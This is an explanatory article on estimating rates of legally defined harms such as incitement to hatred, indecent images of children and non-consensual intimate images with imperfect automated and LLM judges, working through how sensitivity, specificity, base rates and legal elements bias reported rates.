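# Measuring legally defined harms with imperfect automated judges

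## What is an automated judge, and what does it count?

An automated judge is a computer system that decides whether an item, such as a chatbot's reply, a generated image or a post on a social network, belongs to a given category. Companies and researchers use automated judges to estimate how much harmful material an AI system or an online platform puts out. The law defines some of these categories. Depending on the country, an image may be illegal because the person it shows is under 18 or didn't agree to it being made, and a post may be illegal because it incites hatred. Counts of illegal material are easy to get badly wrong. Even a judge with error rates that look excellent can report almost three times as much as there is.

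Many of these counts come from an *evaluation*, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of tasks presented to a model. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. In practice, an evaluator sends the model a batch of prompts, collects the outputs and scores each one. The evaluation is automated if no person judges the individual items. When a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the scoring, the method is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluators can also score existing material this way, such as a sample of yesterday's posts on a platform.

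The main reason to automate judging is volume. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would occupy almost 870,000 people for an eight-hour shift. Even for a much smaller sample, human labelling is slow and expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest replaced human labelling of samples with an LLM. Labelling became about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper at comparable quality, so the company could run daily a study it had run only occasionally. Another reason to automate is privacy. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*,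 automated tools sorted 1.5 million conversations by topic, and no researcher read the messages.

### Two kinds of judge

The older kind of judge is a classifier trained on many examples that people have labelled as inside or outside the category. It learns the distinction from these examples, so nobody has to write the rule down for it. But changing the rule requires collecting new labels and training the classifier again.

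The newer kind is a general model with a prompt. The evaluator gives the model a written policy and the item to be judged, and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a pair of models built for this purpose and stresses that developers can revise the policy without retraining. This helps with legal categories, since laws differ between countries and legislatures amend them. But the wording of the prompt is then part of the judge, so two evaluators who use the same model with different prompts are using different judges.

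Neither kind is always better. OpenAI's technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, found that a model fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms, Llama Guard, did worse than the general model it was built from. This was true on all four subsets of the data, even with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt. Specialised models that accept a new policy caught most violations but also flagged too many posts that didn't violate the policy.

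### Single items and rates

A platform may use a judge to act on single items, for example by removing a post, blocking an image, or sending an item to a human moderator. Someone can also use a judge to estimate a rate, meaning the share of all items that fall into the category, which is the use discussed here.

A judge's mistakes matter differently when it is used to decide about individual posts than when it is used to estimate a rate. If a platform deletes a lawful post, it wrongs a particular person, even if the judge also missed an unlawful post somewhere else. In a rate, those two mistakes cancel, so a judge can be wrong about many items and still get the rate right. When the harm is rare, it is more common for a judge to be right about nearly every item but far off on the rate.

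Pinterest keeps the two uses separate. The models that help enforce its rules also assign risk scores, which Dobi and colleagues use to decide which items to sample more heavily. They then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A separate LLM labels the sampled items, and the risk scores never count as verdicts, so a change in how strictly Pinterest enforces its rules does not by itself change the measured rate.

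### A running example

Suppose an image generator has produced 10,000 images and 100 of them belong to an illegal category, so the *true rate* is 1%. A judge checks all 10,000 images. It flags 90 of the illegal images and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 lawful images and leaves the other 9,702 unflagged.

| | In the category | Outside the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
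| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge has flagged 288 images, so the *reported rate* is 2.88%.

*Sensitivity*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of items in the category that the judge flags, which here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of items outside the category that the judge leaves unflagged, which here is 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the false positive rate. Even with rates this high, the judge flags more lawful images (198) than illegal ones (90), because there are far more lawful images to begin with.

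*Precision* is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. Here it is 90 out of 288, about 31%, so more than two in three flags are false. Precision depends on how common the category is as well as on the judge. OpenAI gives a medical example in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the same report, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and warned that small differences in how it measures could change such figures significantly.

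*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. The judge gets 90 plus 9,702 of them right, which is 97.9%. When the harm is rare, accuracy is the least informative of these measures, because a judge that never flagged anything would score 99%.

The *F1 score* tries to do better by combining precision and sensitivity. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

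F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 comes to 0.46 for the running example. Developers often compare judges by F1, and the larger policy-reading model in the OpenAI technical report scores 82.9% on one moderation dataset and 79.3% on another. But F1 doesn't show whether a judge will overestimate or underestimate a rate. A judge with 90% precision and 60% sensitivity has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% sensitivity. If the true rate in a set of 10,000 images is 1%, the first would report about 0.67% and the second 1.5%.

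Calculating all of these measures requires knowing which 100 images are illegal. In a real check, the evaluator relies on *reference labels*, the answers treated as correct, which usually come from human experts. The evaluator then estimates sensitivity and specificity from a *validation set* of items that have both a reference label and the judge's verdict.

Although 2.88% is a bad estimate, the judge that produced it could still be useful for acting on individual images. A human moderator who looked only at the 288 flagged images would find 90 of the 100 illegal ones while viewing under 3% of the full set.

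### The legal threshold and the cut-off

An example like this one involves two different dividing lines. The *legal threshold* is the line the law draws between what is in the category and what is not, such as a person's 18th birthday. The *cut-off* is the score above which a judge flags an item. Many judges give each item a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the evaluator picks the cut-off.

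Moving the cut-off changes the count, even though the law and the images stay the same. Suppose the evaluator raises the cut-off, and the judge now correctly flags 80 illegal images and wrongly flags 99 lawful ones. The reported rate drops from 2.88% to 1.79%. Anyone who compares the two figures without knowing about the change might conclude that the image generator had become safer.

### Sampling error and judge error

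Evaluators usually judge a sample, which can by chance contain a higher or lower share of harmful material than the full set. This *sampling error* shrinks as the sample grows, as the standard 95% confidence interval shows. If the judge flags 2.88% of a random sample of 10,000 images, the interval runs from about 2.55% to 3.21%. If it flags the same share of a million images, the interval narrows to between 2.85% and 2.91%.

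The true rate of 1% lies outside both intervals. They describe the uncertainty about how often *this judge* flags images, not how often images are illegal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws the same distinction, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two quantities are equal at every possible true rate only if the judge makes no mistakes. The gap between them is *judge error*, and judging more items does not reduce it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a study of how companies test changes to AI products, points out that when a judge's errors bias a comparison, more tasks only make the biased estimate more precise. A huge sample can therefore mislead readers, who may mistake a narrow interval for certainty about the true rate.

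Using a better judge reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often LLM judges, choosing the better of two answers, changed their choice when the answers swapped places. A small model did so 32% of the time, and much stronger models still did so in roughly 12% to 15% of cases. Taking a majority vote among several judges did not reliably fix the problem, since the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

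### From a legal concept to a number

Judge error is only one way a reported rate can go wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from an idea to a statistic. It draws on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. The paper is about testing chatbots with harmful requests, but the same steps can be applied to a legal category. Errors can then arise in the legal concept, the written definition, the judge's application of that definition, or the final number.

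A broad concept allows several reasonable written definitions, so an evaluator has to choose among them. An earlier paper from the same circle of researchers, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it through a list of patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how often each occurs. A colleague might then object that the list leaves out common slurs. It takes no technical knowledge to raise that objection to the definition, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want definitions written down before anyone builds a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues call a fault in writing the definition a *conceptual gap*. In their example, an evaluator applies a definition of toxic speech centred on the United States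 to a system in the United Kingdom.

Some legal definitions depend on facts that the item does not show, such as a person's date of birth, so the evaluator has the judge assess a *proxy*, an observable feature such as apparent age. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the decision to automate itself pushes evaluators towards proxies that a machine can easily score and away from what they set out to measure.

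*Measurement error* is the difference between the judge's verdicts and those the written definition calls for. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an "oracle" that always applies the definition correctly. Where regulation or company policy sets the standard, they suggest thinking of the oracle as an expert ruling on each item. The evaluator wants to know what the oracle would count but has only the judge's verdicts, which can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In one study they discuss, an attack succeeded on 24% of harmful requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

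To turn verdicts into a rate, an evaluator has to choose a denominator. OpenAI's 0.15% was a share of weekly users. Its figure for messages, which also included implicit indicators, was 0.05%. Pinterest weights each item by its views, so one widely seen post can count for more than thousands that nobody opened. The rule for counting matters just as much. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, and the evaluator repeats a request 392 times and counts the attack as successful if any answer is harmful, the chance of success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of a figure of this kind with one based on a single answer per request.

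Checking the judge against reference labels can reveal measurement error, but it cannot reveal a conceptual gap if the labellers worked from the same written definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A text search would apply that definition with perfect sensitivity and specificity, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. In the running example, if the experts who labelled the 10,000 images used a definition narrower than the statute, the true number of illegal images is more than 100, but the table would not show this.

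## Why is a legal category hard for a classifier to judge?

A legal definition is usually a list of conditions, which lawyers call *elements*, and an item belongs to the category only if it meets all of them. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, for example, covers incitement to hatred. In the variant most relevant to online posts, a statement must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures. It must target a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person because they belong to one. It must also be suited to disturbing the public peace.

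A post can meet most of these elements and still be lawful. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, the legal researcher von Cossel (2026) discusses a post that calls ethnic Germans subhuman, using the slang name "potatoes", and demands that they be wiped out. The post calls for violence, and its target qualifies because Germans are a national group. But von Cossel argues that Germans, as the majority in Germany, don't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace element requires, so the post is not an offence under this provision. An automated judge that looks for hateful language would still flag it.

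Each element of a legal definition has its own threshold, and the wording of the statute rarely shows where it is. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), experts classified a comment saying that Muslims should be shot as criminal. They classified a comment demanding "Muslims out" as lawful, since free speech generally protects a bare call for deportation.

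### What a judge can see

A judge can identify some elements directly in the item and infer others from it. The rest depend on outside facts, and an evaluator who doesn't have those facts must use a proxy. The table shows this for section 130(1) and for two offences in the law of England and Wales.

| Element | Where the answer lies | Usual proxy | How the proxy errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incitement to hatred** | | | |
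| Protected target | In the text, often only implied | Names of groups | Misses coded references, flags groups the law leaves out |
| Incites hatred or calls for violence | Inferred from wording and context | Hostile language | Counts too many |
| Suited to disturbing the public peace | Partly outside: audience, situation | Assumed to be met | Counts too many |
| Intent | Outside | Literal wording | Flags irony and quotation, misses veiled incitement |
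| **Indecent photographs of children** | | | |
| Person under 18 | Outside, if the person is real | Apparent age | Flags young-looking adults, misses older-looking minors |
| Indecent | In the image, but a matter of judgment | Nudity | Flags innocent nudity, misses sexualised images of clothed children |
| Deliberately made or shared | Outside | The file exists | Counts too many |
| **Intimate images without consent** | | | |
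| Shows another real person | Outside, unless the judge recognises them | A known face | Misses private individuals |
| Intimate state | In the image | Nudity | Misses some images of people in underwear |
| No consent | Outside | Assumed, or taken from complaints | Counts too many, or too few |
| No reasonable belief in consent | Outside | Ignored | Counts too many |

Hostile language is a poor proxy for illegal speech, though it is the most tempting one. Of the 425 tweets in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) that an earlier project had labelled as abusive or insulting, 0.9% were punishable under the European Union's rule on incitement. Von Cossel notes that in another German dataset, toxicity labels outnumber illegality labels by roughly nine to one.

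Looking for the names of protected groups works better but misses a lot. In the data that Zufall and colleagues collected, writers used a median of 20 expressions for each group, and up to 135. Some were sarcastic, such as "gold pieces" for people of colour. Their model also failed to flag a chant about building a metro line from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which names no group.

Intent is harder still to judge, because German case law requires that the speaker mean to stir up hostility. In the study by Kums and colleagues, the experts left a Nazi-era slogan against communists in the lawful category because they could not reach a definite legal judgment without the author's profile and history. An evaluator who has only the text can do the same, which lowers the count of unlawful texts, or treat every such slogan as sincere, which raises it.

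### Age

The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of a child, which in England and Wales means anyone under 18. An automated judge can only go by how old someone looks, and it errs most often on people close to 18. If nearly all the people shown are adults, its count of images of children will usually be too high, for the same reason as in the running example of 10,000 images.

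The legal test can differ for AI-generated images. The Act also covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs. If such an image conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, even if no such person exists. Apparent age is then the legal element itself rather than a proxy for it. US federal law has a comparable provision for computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor. Another provision covers images altered to show an "identifiable minor" in sexually explicit conduct, for which the real person's age matters again. An evaluator therefore has to know how an image was made before choosing what to ask the judge.

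Indecency can in principle be seen in an image, but English juries judge it by ordinary standards of propriety. A nudity detector doesn't measure this, so it would flag a family's bath-time photo and miss a sexualised picture of a clothed child.

### Consent

The Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended, makes it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. This offence applies only if the person did not consent and the sharer did not reasonably believe that they did. A newer offence applies the same consent test to creating realistic fake intimate images of adults.

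Suppose a couple exchange an intimate photograph by agreement. After they separate, one of them posts the same file online to humiliate the other. The exchange was lawful and the posting is a crime, but no automated judge, however accurate, can tell them apart from the image alone.

An evaluator who assumes that nobody consented will also count consensual images, such as those of adult performers and people who post pictures of themselves. Counting only images that drew a complaint misses people who never learned that the image existed. With an image generator, the user's request can help show whether the person consented. Someone who uploads a photo of a clothed woman and asks for her clothes to be removed probably doesn't have her consent, though the user may be the woman herself. Evaluators have less evidence when they see only the published output, as with many of the images that the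 chatbot Grok produced in January 2026.

### Early experiments on speech

Researchers have tested automated judges on legal categories mostly with speech, where the text contains at least some evidence of many of the legal elements. Zufall and colleagues turned a 2008 EU decision into a series of yes-or-no questions. The decision obliges member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Two lay annotators answered the questions for 1,000 German posts, and a legal expert settled their disagreements. Only 40 of the posts were punishable according to the final answers.

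The team then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the final label directly. It reached an F1 of 0.39, with a precision of 0.69 and a sensitivity of 0.28. A judge with those scores would report about 1.6% of posts as belonging to the category when 4% are labeled that way. Results for models trained on single elements varied widely. F1 was 0.83 for whether a post mentions a group and 0.72 for inciting violence, but 0.11 for inciting hatred and zero for attacks on an individual as a member of a group. The dataset had only 14 examples of each of the last two, which explains part of the failure.

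*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) used a broader standard, made up of eleven definitions from Canada's criminal code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes and the policies of five platforms. Law students checked 488 English posts from existing collections of toxic or hateful comments and found that 22 of them (4.5%) violated at least one definition. Two of the collections focus on implicit or context-dependent hate. Their original labels marked 16 of the 30 sampled posts as hateful, but the law students found no violations among the 30. In a third collection, the original labels marked 8 of 20 posts as hateful and the law students found violations in 10, so the original labels were not always broader than the legal and platform definitions.

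The language models in this study often flagged violations that weren't there. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which definitions a post violated, its average sensitivity was 96.5% and its average precision was 30%. GPT-4, which also had to explain its answers, reached 68% sensitivity and 44% precision. Some explanations contained errors about how serious an offence has to be. For example, GPT-4 cited the crime of advocating genocide, among others, for a post that described women as objects.

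In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) started from 100 English tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful towards women or immigrants. Three experts with training in law or criminology judged each tweet under Greek, Italian and UK law. The experts often disagreed, and all three considered a tweet prosecutable in only 4 cases under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under UK law. For about half the tweets or more, depending on the country, no expert considered the tweet prosecutable.

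### Defamation in 2026

One of the 2026 tasks at GermEval, a series of shared tasks for German language technology, was to find posts that fall under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. These sections cover insults, disparaging factual claims that nobody can show to be true, and deliberate falsehoods about a person. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes one team's entry. The team had 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant.

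Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 for relevant posts and the F1 for all other posts. The best model in their main experiments, Google's Gemma-4 26B, scored 0.733, and 0.72 on the organisers' hidden test set. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.39 of Zufall and colleagues, which was an F1 for punishable posts alone. Gemma's F1 for relevant posts alone was about 0.56, based on a precision of 0.445 and a sensitivity of 0.740, though this was for a different offence and a more common category. A crude method that copied the label of the training tweet with the most similar wording had a macro F1 of 0.644, so a classifier can do fairly well on this dataset using vocabulary alone.

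Gnadt and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller Gemma model, whose macro F1 of 0.741 was nearly equal to the prompted model's. But the fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.702 and a sensitivity of 0.431, so it flagged too few posts, whereas the prompted model flagged too many. On a set of posts where the true rate is 13%, the prompted model would flag about 22% and the fine-tuned one about 8%.

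Some tweets are hard to judge because they don't contain the facts that the legal decision depends on. To decide whether a factual claim is defamatory, a court has to hear evidence about whether it is true. The annotation scheme relies on the text alone, so Gnadt and colleagues instructed their models to treat posts with such claims as not relevant. A tweet that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft would therefore count as lawful. The target can also be unclear. When the team asked Gemma-4 26B, without giving it any examples, whether each tweet had a target the law protects, it responded to 648 tweets with requests for more information instead of usable answers. Once the prompt included examples of answered cases, the model nearly always gave an answer, although the tweets themselves were just as unclear.

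### Does it help to state the law in the prompt?

Giving a model more legal detail sometimes improves its judgments, but by less than one might expect. Gnadt and colleagues tested four open models with increasing amounts of legal detail. Average macro F1 was 0.534 when the prompt gave only the section numbers and titles, 0.567 with a short description of the offence, and 0.559 with all six steps of the annotation scheme in one prompt. Asking about each step separately gave 0.592. Adding labelled examples raised the average from 0.495 to 0.574, and the choice of model mattered more than anything in the prompt.

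OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 with titles alone and 0.716 with separate questions. The better run also included labelled examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the law alone. Every model also had to answer without reasoning first, so the scores may understate what such models can do.

For incitement to hatred, by contrast, models given more abstract information did better than those given concrete legal detail, according to Gnadt and colleagues' summary of *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025). The models received anything from the title of section 130 to its full text, a simplified version or a breakdown into sub-questions. The summary adds that all of them remained well behind legal experts and could barely match lay people who followed an annotation scheme.

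Other experiments had similarly mixed results. Von Cossel gave six models the full text of the statute, definitions of each element and an explanation of how they fit together. Compared with a bare instruction to apply section 130(1), precision rose for four models and fell for two, and it stayed below 0.5 for all six. Korre and colleagues added the relevant national law to prompts for two models and three countries, without examples. The average error fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. With the law in the prompt, average errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.94 points on a four-point scale from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable". A judge that always answered "not prosecutable" would have had an average error of 0.76 points or less.

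Kums and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 83% to 60% when they added descriptions of the offence categories to a prompt with ten examples. This is weak evidence about the effect of stating the law, because the descriptions only named the categories. Non-legal definitions show a similar pattern. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, varied the detail in a general definition of hate speech and found that the effect differed between models and datasets.

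Putting the law in the prompt may have only a weak effect because a statute names its elements without settling hard cases. Another reason is that models don't stay within the provision they receive. Von Cossel's task covered only subsection 1 of section 130, but most of the models prompted directly also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection prohibits. An evaluator who puts the law in the prompt therefore has to check on a validation set whether it helped.

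### Judging element by element

If a single question about illegality is too hard, an evaluator could ask about each element separately and let ordinary software combine the answers. Human annotators without legal training agreed poorly with each other when they had only the text of section 130, but Zufall and colleagues found that a series of simpler questions made them more consistent with each other and with prosecutors.

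Von Cossel tested the idea on language models with Rulemapping, a method in which a lawyer draws the offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions. He works for both a research institute and the company behind the method. On 868 posts where two lay annotators had agreed, the open model Mistral Large reached a precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.89 with the tree, compared with 0.49 and 0.69 with the same legal material in one long prompt. Switching from the long prompt to the tree raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.34 to 0.83 but lowered its sensitivity from 0.99 to 0.84. GPT-4o's estimated rate would have been nearly three times the true rate with the long prompt and almost exactly the true rate with the tree.

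These results should be read with caution. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's precision with the tree was only 0.62, and just nine of those posts were punishable. The reference labels also follow the decision tree that Zufall and colleagues derived from EU law, which has no public-peace element and a narrower list of protected groups than section 130(1). Some of the apparent errors may therefore result from differences between the two definitions.

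The tree did not help every model. GPT-5 mini found 14% of the punishable posts with it, down from 100% with the long prompt, because one wrong "no" on a required element is enough to classify a post as not punishable. If an offence has three required elements, and a judge recognises each one 90% of the time when it is present and makes independent mistakes, it will recognise all three in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the posts that meet them. With six elements, the figure drops to 53%.

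For posts outside the category, the same multiplication reduces false flags. Suppose the judge wrongly marks each element as present 10% of the time when it is absent. A post that meets none of the three elements then has a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged. Among 10,000 posts, 100 of them punishable and the rest meeting no element, the judge would flag 73 punishable posts and about 10 lawful ones, for a reported rate of 0.83%, close to the true 1%.

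But this depends on the errors being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are, because the same model reads the same post for every question. If an angry tone leads it to answer yes on incitement, the tone may also lead it to answer yes on a protected target and a threat to public peace. In the extreme case, where the judge is wrong about all three elements or none, it would flag 90 punishable posts and 990 lawful ones, for a reported rate of 10.8%, even though its accuracy on each element would be unchanged. Von Cossel's results suggest that such shared tendencies exist, since DeepSeek V3 still flagged too much with the tree, while GPT-5 mini and another model flagged too little.

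Near misses inflate the reported rate even when errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 of the lawful posts lack only one element, as the post about "potatoes" does. Each has an 8.1% chance of being flagged, which adds about 80 false flags and roughly doubles the reported rate, to 1.6%. Material that people have already reported as hateful is likely to contain many such posts.

Checking the judge on each element separately therefore helps show where it goes wrong, but those scores can't simply be multiplied to get its accuracy on the whole offence, so the combined verdict must be checked too. However the questions are divided, the judge still won't have facts that the item doesn't contain, such as whether someone consented.

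### One item under several laws

Suppose someone in Europe posts that refugees are vermin and that everyone should hate them. German law protects any "section of the population", which includes refugees, so the post can be criminal there if it meets the other elements of the offence. The EU's minimum standard doesn't cover refugees as such, because the word doesn't single out a race, religion or origin, so the post could be lawful in a member state that goes no further. Zufall and colleagues point out that in the United States, the First Amendment widely protects the expression of hatred towards any group.

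The rate of illegal hate speech can depend considerably on which groups the law protects. Foreigners and migrants were the most frequent target in the posts that Zufall and colleagues collected, and the EU standard doesn't explicitly protect them. In the study by Korre and colleagues, most tweets attacking women fell outside Italy's hate speech law, which doesn't cover gender, but the same tweets might have been punishable in Greece or the UK.

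"Illegal in the EU" combines the laws of many countries. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided the national law complies with EU law. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in full. An automated judge that applied it literally would have to know the law of 27 countries, and it could classify a larger share of content as illegal than it would under any one country's law.

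Two countries may both prohibit an image but count it differently. In England and Wales, a sexual photograph of a 16-year-old falls under the law on indecent images of children. German law has separate provisions for children under 14 and for young people aged 14 to 17, so a count based on the provision for children would leave the photograph out.

Dates matter for the same reason. The age limit in the English law on indecent photographs was 16 until 2004. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult became an offence only in early 2026, so an image that was lawful to make in December 2025 could be criminal to make a few months later. Courts can also change how they read a law without any change to its text. Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, describes pro-Palestinian protesters who were astonished to learn in court that long-standing slogans might now expose them to prosecution. Anyone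 reporting a rate of illegal content therefore needs to state the provision, the jurisdiction and the date of the law that the automated judge applied.

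## How do a judge's errors change the reported harm rate?

Even after an evaluator has settled which law applies, the judge will misclassify some items, and these mistakes change the reported rate in a predictable way. The flagged items are a mixture of correct and false flags. Correct flags, as a share of all items, equal the sensitivity times the true rate. False flags come from the remaining items, whose share is one minus the true rate, and the judge flags these at its false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The reported rate is the sum:

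reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For the running example, this gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, the same 2.88% as counting the flagged images.

The table shows what the same judge would report for 10,000 images at other true rates.

| True rate | Illegal images missed | Lawful images flagged | Reported rate | Reported rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
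| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.00% | – |
| 0.1% | 1 | 200 | 2.09% | 20.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 198 | 2.88% | 2.88 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 10.8% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 46% | 0.92 |

If a judge flags 2% of legal images and 90% of illegal ones, the reported harm rate ranges from 2% for an image generator that produces no illegal images to 90% for one that produces only illegal ones. Each percentage point increase in the true rate raises the reported rate by only 0.88 points.

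This makes progress hard to see. If a developer halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls from 2.88% to 2.44%, a drop of only 15%.

### Where false flags and misses cancel

The reported rate is too high when false flags outnumber misses, as they usually do when harm is rare, and too low when misses outnumber false flags, as they usually do when harm is common. The two cancel when the true rate equals

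(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For the judge in the running example, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%. In a set of 10,000 images with that true rate, the judge would miss about 167 illegal images and wrongly flag about 167 lawful ones. The reported rate would equal the true rate even though the judge misclassified more than 330 images.

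The crossing point can be much higher. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a crossing point of 75%. Such a judge would overestimate almost any harm rate an evaluator is likely to encounter.

When a harm is rare, a judge that misses fewer cases can produce a worse estimate. If the judge in the running example caught every illegal image, its reported rate at a true rate of 1% would rise from 2.88% to 2.98%, because the ten misses would no longer offset some of the false flags. Raising its specificity from 98% to 99% instead would lower the reported rate to 1.89%, much closer to the true rate.

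At a true harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.99% for its false flags to cancel out its missed harms. To be 95% confident that the specificity is at least that high, an evaluator would have to check about 30,000 lawful items and find no false flags.

### Why accuracy and F1 hide the bias

Judges with the same accuracy can produce different harm rates, because accuracy depends on the total number of errors, while the bias in the rate depends on the difference between false flags and misses. The judge in the running example makes 208 errors on 10,000 images, for an accuracy of 97.9%. If another judge also made 208 errors, all of them false flags, its reported rate would be 3.08%. A third could make 208 errors by missing all 100 illegal images and wrongly flagging 108 lawful ones. Its reported rate would be 1.08%, close to the true rate of 1%, and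 would stay at about 1% even if the true rate rose to 10%.

F1 doesn't show the direction of the bias either, because it also adds the two kinds of error together. If an evaluator publishes precision and sensitivity separately, readers can calculate the bias, because the reported rate divided by the true rate equals sensitivity divided by precision. In the running example, the reported rate is 2.88 times the true rate (90% / 31.25%). But precision changes with the true rate, so this ratio applies only to material in which the harm is as common as in the validation set.

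### When a ranking survives

People often want to know which of two AI systems is safer, and a judge can get this right even if both reported rates are wrong. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, then

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is called Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is between 0 and 1, the judge's errors shrink the reported gap between the systems but keep their order, apart from sampling error.

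For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses (8.3%) violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 other responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it preserves more of the gap between systems. However, judge A's reported rate of 19.6% is further from the true 8.3% than judge B's 11.6%.

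Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which an evaluator picks one of three judges to rank five systems. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for the ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the simulated true rates ran from 1% to 50%, and J is a less reliable guide for rare harms because false flags add random noise. With true rates around 1%, detecting the same small gap would take about 11% more responses with judge A than with judge B.

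The simulation also assumed that each judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where the error rates differ. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the first system, but 90% and 70% on the second. Balanced accuracy is 80% on both, so it does not reveal the difference.

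An evaluator who knows roughly how much the judge's error rates differ between two systems can still check whether their reported ranking is reliable. If the judge does better than chance on both systems, its errors alone can't produce a reported gap larger than both the difference in sensitivity and the difference in specificity. In the example, both differences and the reported gap are 14 points, so judge error could explain the entire gap.

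When harms are rare, a small difference in specificity can reverse a ranking. Suppose one image generator has a true rate of 1% and a reported rate of 2.88%, as in the running example. A rival has a true rate of 0.5%, but the judge is slightly less accurate on its style, with a specificity of 97%. The rival's reported rate is 3.4%, so the safer generator looks worse.

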